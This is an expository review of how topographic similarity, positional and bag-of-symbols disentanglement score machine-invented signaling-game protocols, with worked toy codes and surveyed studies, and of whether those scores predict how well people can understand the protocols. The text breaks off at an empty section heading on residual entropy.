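# Topographic Similarity and Other Compositionality Scores as Measures of How Well People Can Understand Machine-Invented Protocols

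## Machine-invented protocols and what a score would have to predict

Emergent communication is a branch of artificial intelligence research in which computer programs, usually small neural networks, develop their own code while learning to solve a task together, without being given a vocabulary or grammar. Researchers call the resulting mapping from meanings to messages a protocol, or an emergent language. The philosopher David Lewis described the basic set-up in 1969, and many machine-learning researchers adopted it between 2016 and 2018. In *Emergent Language*, Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024) survey 181 publications and describe communication between machines and people, not just among machines, as one of the field's fundamental goals.

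Researchers look for internal order in a protocol by computing compositionality scores, which measure how far its messages consist of reusable parts. The most common one, topographic similarity, appears in 26 of the 35 studies that Bailey, Child and Weyde (2026) tabulate in *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages*. A good score does not by itself show that a person could understand the protocol; showing that requires evidence about people. *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication* (Boldt and Mortensen, 2024) discusses a more modest claim, that emergent protocols are easier to interpret than the raw vectors networks can exchange instead, and treats even this as an intuition that still needs an empirical check.

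### The signaling game

Most of these protocols come out of a signaling game between two networks, a sender and a receiver. Take a world of four objects: a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square. The objects differ along two attributes, colour and shape, and each attribute has two values. One round goes like this:

1. The sender receives one object as a row of numbers. A red circle might be (1, 0, 1, 0), where the first pair of digits marks red as against blue and the second pair marks circle as against square.
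2. The sender emits a message, a short string of symbols from a fixed vocabulary. Here that could be two symbols drawn from a, b, x and y.
3. The receiver gets the message but not the object. In a reconstruction game it must output the colour and the shape. In a referential game it must pick the object out of a set of candidates.
4. The training procedure compares the answer with the original object and adjusts both networks so that successful behaviour becomes more likely.

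The fourth step is technically difficult because neural networks normally learn by tracing an error backwards through smooth calculations, and choosing one symbol over another is not smooth. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) trained the receiver in the normal way and the sender by REINFORCE, a trial-and-error method that makes a symbol more probable after rounds that went well. Their games were far larger than the four-object world. In one setting, each input had two attributes with 100 possible values each, giving 100² = 10,000 inputs, and the sender could write three symbols from a vocabulary of 100, giving a million possible messages.

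They also kept a tenth of the inputs out of training. These inputs were new combinations of values that appeared in training. For example, the networks might train on blue triangles and red circles but see a blue circle only in the test. Generalization accuracy measures success on these held-out inputs.

*Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) points out that a referential game whose candidates include every possible object is a reconstruction game. With fewer candidates, the protocol can encode less about each object. If the receiver only has to tell red objects from blue ones, a message about colour is enough, and the protocol may never encode shape. Chaabouni and colleagues chose reconstruction partly to avoid this dependence on the distractors.

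Researchers now run the same game with large language models as players. In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), two such agents play 200 rounds with four candidates in each, and a rank correlation over all 28 pairs of objects measures compositionality. The scoring is nearly the same as in the classic experiments, but the networks in those experiments started without any language, whereas a large language model has already learned the patterns of human language.

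### Why the code has no given meaning for people

Before training, as Boldt and Mortensen put it, the sender's messages do not "mean" anything. They acquire a use because the two networks adapt to each other. In the toy world, each message is two symbols from a vocabulary of four, so there are 16 possible messages and 16 × 15 × 14 × 13 = 43,680 ways to give four objects four different messages. A receiver that has learned any one of these assignments will score perfectly with it. The networks' design and the course of training make some assignments likelier than others, but the reward depends only on how well the two networks work together, not on whether a person can understand the messages.

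An outsider who wants to decode a machine-invented protocol must first work out what its units are. In a human language, meaningless sounds or letters combine into words, which carry the meaning. Bailey and colleagues warn that an emergent protocol may lack these two layers, so an analyst does not know in advance whether to look for meaning in single symbols, in groups of symbols or only in the whole message. *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language* (2025) presents an algorithm for finding the smallest meaningful units and validates it on human and synthetic languages, because no true list of units exists for an emergent one. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) treats interpretation as a separate step after training, since such a language "is not designed for human readability". In *Emerging Grounded Shared Vocabularies Between Human and Machine* (2022), Kouwenhoven,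 Verhoef and colleagues raise the same problem for human–machine communication and propose that people should help build the vocabulary from the start.

### Compositional and holistic protocols

A protocol is compositional if the meaning of a message follows from the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. It is holistic if each message has to be memorized whole because its parts carry no meaning. Human languages contain both kinds of expression. *Deep neural networks and humans both benefit from compositional language structure* (Galke, Ram and Raviv, 2024) gives the example of "white horse", which anyone who knows the two words can work out, and its German equivalent "Schimmel", which contains neither the German word for white nor the one for horse.

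Three small codes for the four objects will serve as test cases for the scores.

| Object | ORDERED | REORDERED | SCRAMBLED |
|---|---|---|---|
| red circle | ax | ax | ax |
| red square | ay | ya | by |
| blue circle | bx | bx | ay |
| blue square | by | yb | bx |

In ORDERED the first letter gives the colour (a for red, b for blue) and the second gives the shape (x for circle, y for square). REORDERED keeps all four letter meanings but puts the shape first for squares. It is still compositional. French similarly puts some adjectives before the noun and others after it.

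SCRAMBLED uses the same four messages as ORDERED but assigns them differently. The first letter still indicates the shape, with a for circles and b for squares. The second letter has no meaning by itself, because x ends the messages for red circle and blue square, while y ends those for red square and blue circle. A reader needs to know the shape to work out the colour from the second letter.

SCRAMBLED is tangled but not purely holistic, and no code using these four messages could be. There are only three ways to split four objects into two pairs: by colour, by shape, or diagonally (red circle with blue square, red square with blue circle). Each letter position makes one of these splits, and the two positions must make different ones, or two objects would share a message. At least one position therefore always follows colour or shape. A fully holistic code needs other messages, such as aa,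 bb, xx and yy, where no symbol appears in more than one message.

### Intelligibility as something to test

A protocol can work perfectly for its users and still be hard for anyone else to understand. Smith (2018), in *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty*, reports that when the same two people used an artificial language together repeatedly, it stayed largely holistic, which suited them well but would have been hard for a newcomer to learn. Success in the game is therefore not evidence that outsiders can understand the protocol. A researcher's own inspection, used in 20 of the 35 studies in the table of Bailey and colleagues, is also a weak test, because the researcher sees the messages and their meanings side by side and can study them for as long as necessary.

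Intelligibility, as the word is used here, is how well people can learn a protocol, read its messages and produce correct ones. Four measurements on people pin it down:

- the number of trials they need to reach a set level of accuracy
- how often they find the right object when they see a message
- how often they give the right message when they see an object
- how well they read and produce messages for held-out combinations

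Raviv, de Heer Kloots and Meyer (2021) ran such a test in *What makes a language easy to learn?* They taught each of 100 adults one of ten miniature languages, with ten learners per language. Participants in an earlier experiment had invented the languages to describe moving shapes. The learners first watched scenes with their labels, then chose the scene that matched a label, and then typed the label for a scene. When choosing, they had four candidate scenes in the early blocks and eight in the last. After nine exposures to each of 23 labels, they took a memory test on the same scenes and a test on 13 new ones.

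Accuracy at choosing a scene can't be compared directly with accuracy at typing a label, because a person who guesses among four scenes will be right a quarter of the time but will almost never type a six-letter label correctly by luck. Raviv and colleagues had planned to mark typed labels only as right or wrong. They found this too crude, because one wrong letter in six counted as total failure, so they added a measure of how similar the typed label was to the correct one.

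The small codes show why reading, producing and generalizing need separate measurement. Suppose someone has learned the first three messages of each code and now meets the blue square. In ORDERED, the learner can combine known parts to get *by*. In REORDERED, the learner knows the right letters but has seen only one square, so must guess their order. Reading the message *yb* would still be easy. In SCRAMBLED, the learner would probably reason that squares begin with *b* and that the one blue thing so far ended in *y*, but the resulting *by* already means red square. A clever learner might still find *bx* by elimination, which is a good reason to test people on larger sets. For example, Perkins (2021), in *Neural networks can understand compositional functions that humans do not*, held out three of 25 colour–shape combinations in one version of an experiment on people.

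### From a score to a human reader

Experiments on people are slow, and a computer can score a protocol as soon as training ends. Hence the appeal of a proxy, a quantity that researchers measure in place of another that is harder to get at. A proxy is useful only as far as it predicts that other quantity. To use a compositionality score as a proxy for intelligibility is to rely on a chain of three claims:

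1. The score detects compositional structure.
2. Compositional structure helps neural networks that learn the protocol.
3. What helps neural networks, or what is compositional, also helps people.

The first claim is about the score itself, and it can be checked on codes whose structure is known. REORDERED is a fair challenge because its letters never change their meaning, yet any score that relies on each position having a fixed role will be lower for it. Bailey and colleagues note that synonyms and free word order, both common in human languages, lower topographic similarity in the same way.

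The second claim concerns only machines and covers two benefits, generalization accuracy and acquisition speed (how fast a new network learns an existing protocol). Chaabouni and colleagues found that their scores correlated with how fast new networks learned, but not with how well the original pair generalized. In *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, Kharitonov and Baroni (2020) argue that neither benefit is tied to compositionality, based on experiments with hand-written protocols.

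The argument depends most on the third claim, which authors tend to assert in passing. Chaabouni and colleagues write that compositional codes are "certainly easier to read out by humans", and offer as evidence their own difficulty in analysing tangled ones. They may well be right, but Perkins argues that the ways networks can combine symbols only partly overlap with the ways people can. If so, a network's success with a code is a poor guide to a person's. Galke and colleagues report that people and networks both benefit from structure when they learn the same languages, but people invented those languages, so the result may not carry over to codes invented by machines.

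The "or" in the third claim also matters, because if compositional structure helps people directly, the argument does not depend on the networks. Results about generalization or acquisition speed in machines would then not be evidence for or against intelligibility.

Good evidence for each claim separately would still not be enough, because correlation does not pass reliably along a chain. If one quantity correlates with a second at *r* and the second with a third at *s*, the correlation between the first and the third can be as low as

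*rs* − √((1 − *r*²)(1 − *s*²)).

If both correlations are 0.7, a respectable figure in behavioural research, the lower limit for the implied correlation is −0.02, so there may be no relation at all. For a chain of three correlations of 0.9, the lower limit is only about 0.22. Even these limits hold only if all the measurements come from the same set of protocols, and studies of networks and studies of people have mostly used different ones. A more direct test is to score a set of protocols, teach those same protocols to people and compare the results with the scores.

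Such a comparison could expose two kinds of error. A score might rate an opaque code high, such as one with a perfectly regular rule that no person would spot, and a researcher would then trust a protocol that nobody can read. Or it might rate a readable code low, as could happen to REORDERED, and the researcher would discard a usable protocol. Perkins reports examples of both. A fairly good overall correlation can hide either error if it depends on the extremes, since almost any score will separate ORDERED from random strings. Trained networks seldom produce such clear-cut cases. In the setting that Chaabouni and colleagues examined most closely, even the most compositional protocols fell far short of the maximum on all three of their scores, so a proxy would have to work in that middle range.

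## Topographic similarity

Topographic similarity (topsim) rests on the idea that a compositional protocol gives similar messages to similar meanings. If one piece of a message always stands for red, the messages for any two red objects will share that piece. Henry Brighton and Simon Kirby turned this idea into a measure in 2006, while simulating how compositional languages could have evolved among people. In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (2018), Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues applied it to deep neural networks, and most later studies follow their version.

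### Computing the score

The calculation has four steps:

1. List every pair of meanings. With *n* meanings there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so the four-object world has six.
2. Measure how far apart the two meanings in each pair are. The simplest way is to count the attributes on which they differ.
3. Measure how far apart their messages are. The usual choice is edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance: the smallest number of single-symbol insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one message into the other.
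4. Rank the pairs by meaning distance, rank them again by message distance, and correlate the two rankings.

The result is a Spearman correlation:

topsim = Σ(*r* − *r̄*)(*s* − *s̄*) / √(Σ(*r* − *r̄*)² × Σ(*s* − *s̄*)²)

*r* is a pair's rank by meaning distance, *s* is its rank by message distance, *r̄* and *s̄* are the average ranks, and the sums run over all pairs. Tied pairs each get the average of the ranks they occupy. A score of 1 means that the two rankings agree completely, and 0 means that they are unrelated. A negative score means that closer meanings tend to have more distant messages.

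The table gives the distances for the three small codes.

| Pair | Attributes that differ | Edit distance, ORDERED | Edit distance, REORDERED | Edit distance, SCRAMBLED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red circle, red square | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| red circle, blue circle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| red circle, blue square | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| red square, blue circle | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| red square, blue square | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
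| blue circle, blue square | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| **Topsim** | | **1** | **0.5** | **−0.5** |

ORDERED scores 1 because its message distances match the meaning distances in every row. For REORDERED, four pairs of meanings differ in one attribute and share ranks 1 to 4, which average 2.5. The other two average 5.5. The mean rank is 3.5, so the deviations are −1 and +2. Among the messages, two pairs are one edit apart (average rank 1.5, deviation −2) and four are two edits apart (average rank 4.5, deviation +1). Multiplying the deviations row by row gives −1 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 − 1 = 6. The squared deviations add up to 12 in each list, so topsim is 6/12 = 0.5. For SCRAMBLED, the products add up to −6.

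REORDERED loses half its score on two pairs, the two red objects and the two blue ones. The messages for the red objects, *ax* and *ya*, both contain the *a* for red. But edit distance has no operation for moving a letter, so turning one message into the other takes two edits, as many as if they had no letter in common. The varying order makes messages harder for a person to write but hardly any harder to read, and topsim cannot separate the two tasks.

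The scale does not run from holistic at the bottom to compositional at the top. The fully holistic code *aa*, *bb*, *xx*, *yy* has no defined score, because every pair of messages is two edits apart and a correlation requires both lists of distances to vary. SCRAMBLED gets a negative score even though its first letter reliably indicates the shape.

In a world this small, a protocol can also score well by chance. Of the 24 ways to assign ORDERED's four messages to the four objects, eight score 1 and sixteen score −0.5. The average is 0, but a random assignment has a one in three chance of a perfect score. To check for luck, Lazaridou and colleagues used a permutation test, which shuffles the messages among the meanings many times and checks how often the shuffled protocol scores as high as the real one. In large worlds, even a tiny score can pass this test. One of their protocols for describing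 images had a topsim of 0.006 and passed at the 1% level. Passing means only that the score is unlikely to be due to chance, and a score as low as 0.006 is of no use to a reader.

In large worlds, the score also depends on a small share of the pairs. With two attributes of 100 values each, as in the setting that Chaabouni and colleagues examined most closely, only about 2% of pairs share a value. All the others differ on both attributes, so they are all the same maximum distance apart. Topsim then depends on whether messages in that 2% of pairs are closer together than messages in the other pairs.

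### Changes that leave the score alone

Edit distance depends only on whether symbols are the same or different, so renaming the symbols consistently has no effect on topsim. For example, a code for English speakers that uses *r* for red, *b* for blue, *c* for circle and *s* for square has a score of 1. Swapping the first two, so that *r* means blue and *b* means red, leaves the score at 1, though people would probably make mistakes with the new code for quite a while.

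Topsim can also ignore the order of positions. Some researchers compare messages position by position and count the mismatches (Hamming distance). Under that measure, rearranging the positions in the same way for every message leaves topsim unchanged. This seems to matter little for two-letter messages, where it only turns "colour, shape" into "shape, colour", but it matters more when each attribute value takes several letters. In *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication*, Gilberti, Storks and Dai (2026) constructed one code that places the three-letter units *abc*, *hij* and *xyz* side by side as *abchijxyz*, and another that alternates their letters to give *ahxbiycjz*. A person might spot the repeated units in the first code, but the second code splits them up, so they no longer appear as chunks.

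Gilberti and colleagues used edit distance, which does not guarantee identical scores, but the scores were very close, at 0.628 for the side-by-side code and 0.624 for the interleaved one. Receiver networks needed the same average number of training rounds for both. Finding out whether people would find them equally easy takes an experiment, which is why Perkins showed people codes with shuffled letters.

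Languages with quite different kinds of structure can also get the same score. Chaabouni and colleagues call topsim "agnostic" about the type of composition, and illustrate this with two hand-made languages for 16 meanings that both score 0.75. In one, each symbol keeps its meaning wherever it appears, while in the other, meaning depends more on a symbol's position. A person would need different instructions to read each language, and couldn't tell from the topsim score which instructions to use.

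A positive topsim score does not show that the agents are communicating. Lazaridou and colleagues also examined messages from untrained networks, which did no better than chance at the game. Similar objects still got somewhat similar messages, because a neural network tends to turn similar inputs into similar outputs. Topsim also measures only the sender's behavior. As Bailey and colleagues report, Perkins pointed out that it does not show whether the receiver treats the messages as made of parts.

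### Choices that move the number

Two research teams can report different topsim scores for the same protocol because they measure distance differently. Of the 26 studies in the survey by Bailey and colleagues that use topsim, 24 appear to use edit distance between messages. To compare meanings, 12 use cosine distance or similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors (rows of numbers), and 10 count mismatching attributes.

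The two methods rank pairs of objects identically when every object has exactly one value for each attribute, because cosine similarity is then the share of attributes that match. The rankings can differ when objects have different numbers of features, as in the first experiments of Lazaridou and colleagues. Their objects were 463 concepts, such as cat and sofa, described by 573 yes-or-no features, such as having a tail. About 11 features were true of each concept.

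The choice of which attributes to count matters more. In one game that Lazaridou and colleagues ran on images, the sender used five messages that sorted the objects perfectly by colour. People could easily learn this code. Its topsim was only 0.06, because the researchers' list of attributes also included shape, location and floor colour, and the messages carried no information about them. The low score is a fair measure of whether the protocol builds complex meanings out of parts, but it is a very poor guide to how hard the messages are to read.

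The score also depends on how the analyst divides up the meanings. The Spanish verb ending *-amos* expresses first person, plural and present tense together, and no part of it stands for the plural alone. Gilberti and colleagues built an artificial code with the same property, in which one unit covers a combination of two attributes. The same messages scored 0.238 when they counted those attributes separately and about 0.41 when they treated them as one.

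All of this assumes that the researcher knows the attributes, but there may be no agreed list of them for photographs. Three of the 26 studies therefore took meaning distances from embeddings, the rows of numbers that a neural network converts an image into. Two used embeddings from a separately trained vision model, and in both topsim predicted generalization poorly. The third used the agents' own internal representations, an approach Bailey and colleagues recommend.

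Their reasoning makes sense for testing whether messages are orderly with respect to what the agents represent, but following it may make the score a worse measure of how well people can understand the protocol. A protocol could perfectly match the similarities in the network's representations and score high, while a person looking at the same photographs would find no pattern, because the network groups them by features that people do not notice.

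### The size of the channel

Channel capacity is the number of different messages a sender could write, which equals the vocabulary size raised to the power of the message length. In an appendix, Chaabouni and colleagues report that average topsim fell as capacity grew. They regard this as a fault in the measure, since a good score should reflect a protocol's structure regardless of the channel.

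Spare room in the messages could lower the score without making a code much harder to read. Suppose ORDERED had a third, meaningless letter, so that its messages became *axp*, *ayp*, *bxq* and *byp*. The first two letters would work exactly as before and a reader could ignore the third, but the single *q* would lower topsim from 1 to 0.67.

Another of Chaabouni and colleagues' hand-made languages scores only 0.82 for a similar reason, even though it is perfectly regular. It uses two symbols for the first attribute and one for the second. Changing the first attribute sometimes alters one symbol and sometimes two, but either change counts as one step in meaning.

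But the protocols may also have become less compositional. A sender with many spare messages has less need to reuse parts, and Bailey and colleagues conclude from their survey that compositionality emerges only if the vocabulary is smaller than the number of meanings. A falling average could therefore reflect a fault in the measure, a real change in the protocols, or both.

The trend isn't universal either. In the concept game of Lazaridou and colleagues, topsim rose from 0.13 to 0.26 as the maximum message length went from two symbols to ten. With two symbols, the sender used only 31 different messages for 363 training concepts, so each message covered about 11 concepts on average. Longer messages let the sender distinguish between concepts that had shared a message.

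Comparing topsim across channels of different sizes is therefore risky. Chaabouni and colleagues avoided the problem by calculating their correlations separately for each combination of input size, vocabulary size and message length. A study comparing topsim with human performance would have to do the same, or it might attribute to topsim an effect of longer messages or a larger vocabulary.

### What the score tracks when agents look at pictures

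Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024), in *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, found that topsim also correlates with how similarly the sender and receiver represent images. Their agents played a referential game with photographs. Both agents used the same fixed vision model, but each learned its own way of transforming that model's output, so their representations could differ. The researchers measured the similarity of every pair of images inside the sender, did the same inside the receiver, and took the Spearman correlation of the two lists. The calculation is the same as for topsim, with the receiver's representations in place of the messages.

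During training, the agents' representations grew more like each other and less like those of the vision model they started from. Across runs, this similarity between the agents correlated with topsim at *r* = 0.838. Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that topsim indirectly measures alignment between the agents. They suggest that orderly messages make it easier for the receiver to match the sender's representations.

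The correlation does not establish that mechanism, because runs in which training went well could score high on both measures. But it does raise the possibility that a change in topsim reflects two networks adapting to each other, which helps a person only if the networks agree on something people can perceive. There is some evidence that these agents did not, since after training only on photographs, they could still tell apart pairs of images made of pure random noise more often than chance.

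The researchers then added a training penalty that kept both agents' representations close to those of the original vision model, and topsim rose. To test whether the more orderly messages were also more useful, they used image pairs from Winoground, a test set whose captions contain the same words in different arrangements, such as a tree that smashed into a car and a car that smashed into a tree. The agents did no better on these pairs than agents trained without the penalty. The test was hard for them because their training photographs had not been chosen to teach such contrasts. Still, people use composition in large part to say who did what to whom, and the higher topsim did not help the agents do this.

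### Spanish and Arabic on the same scale

To use topsim as evidence about human readers, it helps to know how human languages score on it. Gilberti and colleagues used verbs to compare human languages with machine-invented ones. They drew 50 small samples each from Spanish and Arabic conjugation tables and treated every verb form as a message about three attributes: root, tense and person. They then trained networks on a matching game with 42 "roots", two values for a second attribute and three for a third. The networks had only eight characters, so they had to combine them into larger units, as human languages do.

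Most of the emergent protocols scored lower than the natural languages. They averaged 0.247, and only one, at 0.507, reached the range of the Spanish and Arabic samples. The researchers also penalized certain neighbouring characters as a crude imitation of pronunciation rules. This raised topsim in two versions of the game but not in the one they compared with the natural languages.

The gap suggests that the networks' codes have less of the regularity found in human verb systems. The comparison is rough, though, because real verb forms use a larger alphabet and vary more in length, and two languages are a small sample.

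How high regular codes score is at least as informative for interpreting a topsim score as the gap between scores. The perfectly regular side-by-side code scored only 0.628. When dozens of units are spelled with eight or nine characters, some will resemble each other by accident, so replacing one value with another changes more letters in some cases than in others. A regular code with units of varying length scored 0.451.

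Spanish shows the same effect. *Hablo* (I speak) and *hablas* (you speak) differ in one attribute and are two edits apart. *Hablo* and *como* (I eat) also differ in one attribute, but they are four edits apart because the root takes up most of the word. This difference doesn't make Spanish verbs irregular or hard to read. Depending on the setting, a score of 0.5 may therefore come from a seriously flawed code or from an orderly human language.

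### The argument for keeping it

Bailey and colleagues know most of these weaknesses but still recommend that the field converge on two measures of compositionality, topsim and generalization, mainly because both have proved usable when the concepts in each input are uncertain. Most other scores require a known list of those concepts. Topsim also detects many forms of composition without the researcher having to specify one in advance. A common measure would make results easier to compare, at least between studies with similar channels and distances.

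They want a family of topsim versions with different distance measures, so that free word order and synonyms no longer lower a protocol's score, and they know of no systematic study of such alternatives. For word order, they suggest Jaccard similarity, the number of different symbols that two messages share divided by the number of different symbols that appear in either.

This works as they hope on the small codes. *Ax* and *ya* share one symbol out of three, as *ax* and *ay* do, so the score for REORDERED rises from 0.5 to 1, while SCRAMBLED stays at −0.5.

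Jaccard similarity ignores order, however, so it can miss structure in codes where order carries meaning. Consider a code in which *aa* means red circle, *ab* red square, *ba* blue circle and *bb* blue square. The first letter always gives the colour and the second always gives the shape, and with edit distance the code scores 1. Under Jaccard similarity *ab* and *ba* count as identical, although they describe objects with nothing in common, and topsim drops to 0. A researcher would need to know whether order carries meaning before choosing the distance, but may not know this yet about an unfamiliar protocol. Reporting both versions would be safer than picking one.

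Synonyms are harder to handle. Suppose ORDERED used *c* instead of *a* for red before squares, so that red square became *cy*. A person would have one more word to learn, but topsim would fall to 0.71. Jaccard similarity would give the same figure, because *ax* and *cy* share no symbols. To count them as close, the distance measure would have to include the fact that *a* and *c* both mean red, which only someone who had already decoded that part of the protocol would know.

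Negation also causes trouble for topographic similarity, because adding a single word can reverse what a sentence means while leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. Bailey and colleagues cite an estimate that between 9% and 32% of English sentences contain a negation. The problem has hardly come up in signaling games, since most of them use simple worlds without negation, but it would come up in any protocol rich enough that people would want to use it to talk to machines.

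## Positional and bag-of-symbols disentanglement

Topsim does not distinguish between types of composition, so Chaabouni and colleagues proposed two narrower scores, each for a common way to build a message. Positional disentanglement (posdis) is high if each position in the message encodes a single attribute, as in "red circle", where the colour comes first. Bag-of-symbols disentanglement (bosdis) is high if each symbol encodes a single attribute wherever it appears, as in "dogs and cats", which means the same as "cats and dogs".

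### Entropy and mutual information

Both scores use two quantities from information theory. Entropy measures how unpredictable something is, usually in bits. A letter that never changes has an entropy of 0, a letter that is *a* half the time and *b* half the time has 1 bit, and a letter with four equally common values has 2 bits. In general,

H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the share of messages with a given letter and the sum runs over all the letters.

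Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In the four-object world, half the objects are red, so a reader starts with 1 bit of uncertainty about colour. A letter that always reveals the colour carries 1 bit of information about it. A letter that reveals the colour in half the messages and nothing about it in the rest carries 0.5 bits. Mutual information counts any reliable link between letters and attributes, including one that no person would notice.

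### Computing the two scores

To compute posdis, take one position and find the attribute it is most informative about. Subtract its information about the runner-up, divide by the position's entropy, and average over positions:

posdis = (1/*L*) Σ [I(*s*ⱼ; best) − I(*s*ⱼ; second)] / H(*s*ⱼ)

*L* is the message length, *s*ⱼ is the symbol in position *j*, and I is mutual information. Positions whose symbol never changes have no entropy, and Chaabouni and colleagues leave them out. Bosdis replaces positions with counts:

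bosdis = (1/*V*) Σ [I(*n*ₖ; best) − I(*n*ₖ; second)] / H(*n*ₖ)

*V* is the size of the vocabulary and *n*ₖ is the number of times symbol *k* appears in a message. The subtraction lowers the score of a position or symbol that two attributes share. The division lowers the score further if the symbol also varies for reasons unrelated to its main attribute.

In ORDERED, each position has 1 bit of entropy and carries 1 bit about its own attribute and none about the other, so posdis is 1. The count of *a* is 1 for red objects and 0 for blue ones, and the count of each other letter likewise depends on a single attribute, so bosdis is also 1.

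The first letters in REORDERED are *a*, *y*, *b* and *y*, which have an entropy of 1.5 bits. The first letter always identifies the shape, because *a* and *b* begin only words for circles and *y* begins only words for squares, but it identifies the colour only when it is *a* or *b*. It therefore carries 1 bit of information about shape and 0.5 bits about colour, so the first position scores (1 − 0.5)/1.5 = 0.33, as does the second. Bosdis is 1, since each letter keeps its meaning when it moves.

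In SCRAMBLED, the first position gives the shape and scores 1. The second carries no information about either attribute by itself and scores 0, so posdis is 0.5. Bosdis is also 0.5, because *a* and *b* score 1 while *x* and *y* score 0.

The table adds two codes from the discussion of topsim. It lists their messages in the usual order: red circle, red square, blue circle, blue square.

| Code | Topsim | Posdis | Bosdis |
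|---|---|---|---|
| ORDERED (*ax, ay, bx, by*) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| REORDERED (*ax, ya, bx, yb*) | 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 |
| SCRAMBLED (*ax, by, ay, bx*) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Order carries meaning (*aa, ab, ba, bb*) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fully holistic (*aa, bb, xx, yy*) | undefined | 0 | 0 |

Topsim scores REORDERED well above SCRAMBLED, while posdis scores it lower. REORDERED is easier for someone who only has to read messages, so topsim's ranking is better here. Posdis scores SCRAMBLED higher because SCRAMBLED's one perfect position and one useless position have a higher average than REORDERED's two positions, which each mix shape with some colour.

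Bosdis already tolerates free word order, as Bailey and colleagues want topsim to do. It has the same drawback as Jaccard similarity, in that the code in the fourth row, where order carries meaning, scores 0. The last row shows an advantage of both new scores, which give a fully holistic code a score of 0, while topsim is undefined.

A protocol can score perfectly on both measures without expressing every attribute. If *aa* meant any red object and *bb* any blue one, every position and every letter would carry information about colour alone, so posdis and bosdis would both be 1 even though the code doesn't convey shape. The scores are therefore meaningful only alongside a measure of the receiver's performance.

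### Three miniature languages and two trained ones

The hand-made languages that Chaabouni and colleagues used to illustrate topsim also show how the three scores can differ. Each language covers two attributes with four values and uses three symbols per message.

| Language | How it works | Topsim | Posdis | Bosdis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang1 | The first two symbols give one attribute, the last gives the other | 0.82 | 1 | 0.42 |
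| Lang2 | Mostly positional, with irregular messages for one value | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| Lang3 | Each symbol has one meaning, and the order varies | 0.75 | 0.43 | 1 |

A person could read Lang3 with a list of eight symbols. Lang1 requires two lists, because the symbol 0 helps name a value of the first attribute at the start of a message but names a value of the second attribute at the end. Lang1 gets a perfect posdis with three positions for two attributes, although Perkins writes that posdis and bosdis require as many positions as attributes. A word can span several positions as long as no position serves two attributes.

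Chaabouni and colleagues also analyzed a trained protocol with a posdis of 0.70, close to the highest their networks reached. Its three-symbol messages described inputs with two attributes, each with 100 possible values. The third symbol mostly encoded the first attribute, and the second symbol mostly encoded the second attribute. To see how much each symbol mattered, they shuffled symbols between messages and fed the results to the trained receiver.

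The receiver still got the first attribute right 89% of the time when only the third symbol was intact, and the second attribute right 68% of the time when only the second symbol was intact. The first symbol was nearly useless alone, but it resolved ambiguities in the other two, and shuffling it cut the share of inputs with both attributes right to 61%. A person with two lists of about 100 symbols might understand much of this protocol, but would then find many exceptions.

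Another protocol from the same setting worked just as well for its networks, with over 99% accuracy, but had a posdis of 0.05. No single symbol let the receiver identify either attribute more than 8% of the time, and shuffling any one symbol left at most 8% of inputs fully right. A list of symbol meanings would be of little use for this protocol. The two cases suggest that posdis tracks how much of a message a codebreaker could work out by looking up symbols one at a time.

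### How far the scores agree

If several scores measure one property, they should rank protocols in roughly the same order. Across all the successful training runs of Chaabouni and colleagues, the Spearman correlations were 0.08 between topsim and posdis, 0.38 between topsim and bosdis, and 0.31 between posdis and bosdis. A correlation of 0.08 means that a protocol's rank on topsim barely predicts its rank on posdis. The team found it reassuring that all three correlations were statistically significant, but with a thousand or more protocols, even a correlation of 0.08 is significant.

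Some disagreement is to be expected because posdis and bosdis reward different kinds of composition. The figures also pool protocols from games and channels of many sizes. Bosdis and topsim both fell as channel capacity grew, which could make them look more alike than they are and hide agreement with posdis.

Another result from the same paper suggests that the scores agree much better within a single setting. For protocols with three symbols and a vocabulary of 100, topsim and posdis each correlated at 0.87 with how fast new networks learned the protocol, and bosdis correlated at 0.85. Because topsim and posdis both correlate at 0.87 with the same quantity, they must correlate with each other at 0.51 or more.

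Kaszyński (2026), in *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, found something similar. The senders in that study watched videos of a ball on a ramp and sent messages about its elasticity and friction. Across 80 training runs of one setting, topsim and posdis correlated at 0.669, although Kaszyński used a different formula for posdis.

If an experiment with people uses protocols from a single setting, all three scores might predict human performance about equally well, making it hard to tell which one accounts for that performance. With protocols from many settings, the conclusion could depend heavily on which score is used. In either case, a result for posdis would not automatically hold for "compositionality".

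A low value on one score can also result from the sender's design. Carmeli, Meir and Belinkov (2026), in *CTD*, first trained agents on single concepts, such as "blue", and then had the sender describe whole objects with words from the codebook it had learned. On a set of 100,000 objects with five attributes, the receiver made no errors and each concept matched exactly one word, so the code amounted to a 50-word dictionary. Bosdis was 0.98, but posdis was 0.05 because the sender's messages were unordered bags of words, in which position carried no information. Anyone who looked only at posdis would have rejected the code.

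Their other results show that bosdis can drop for reasons that have little to do with readability. On images of coloured shapes, words and concepts again matched one to one, but bosdis was only 0.84. The likely cause is the small test set of 34 different phrases. With so few phrases, some colours appear more often with certain shapes by chance, so the word for red seems to carry information about shape. Chance associations of the expected size would account for roughly the whole gap between 0.84 and the maximum score of 1.

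On images of two handwritten digits, bosdis fell to 0.26, although the best one-to-one matching of words to digits scored 0.95. The same digit can appear on the left or the right, so the count of the word for 3 probably gives equal information about both positions. The formula treats that as entanglement, even though a person would read the message as "three, seven".

### Residual entropy

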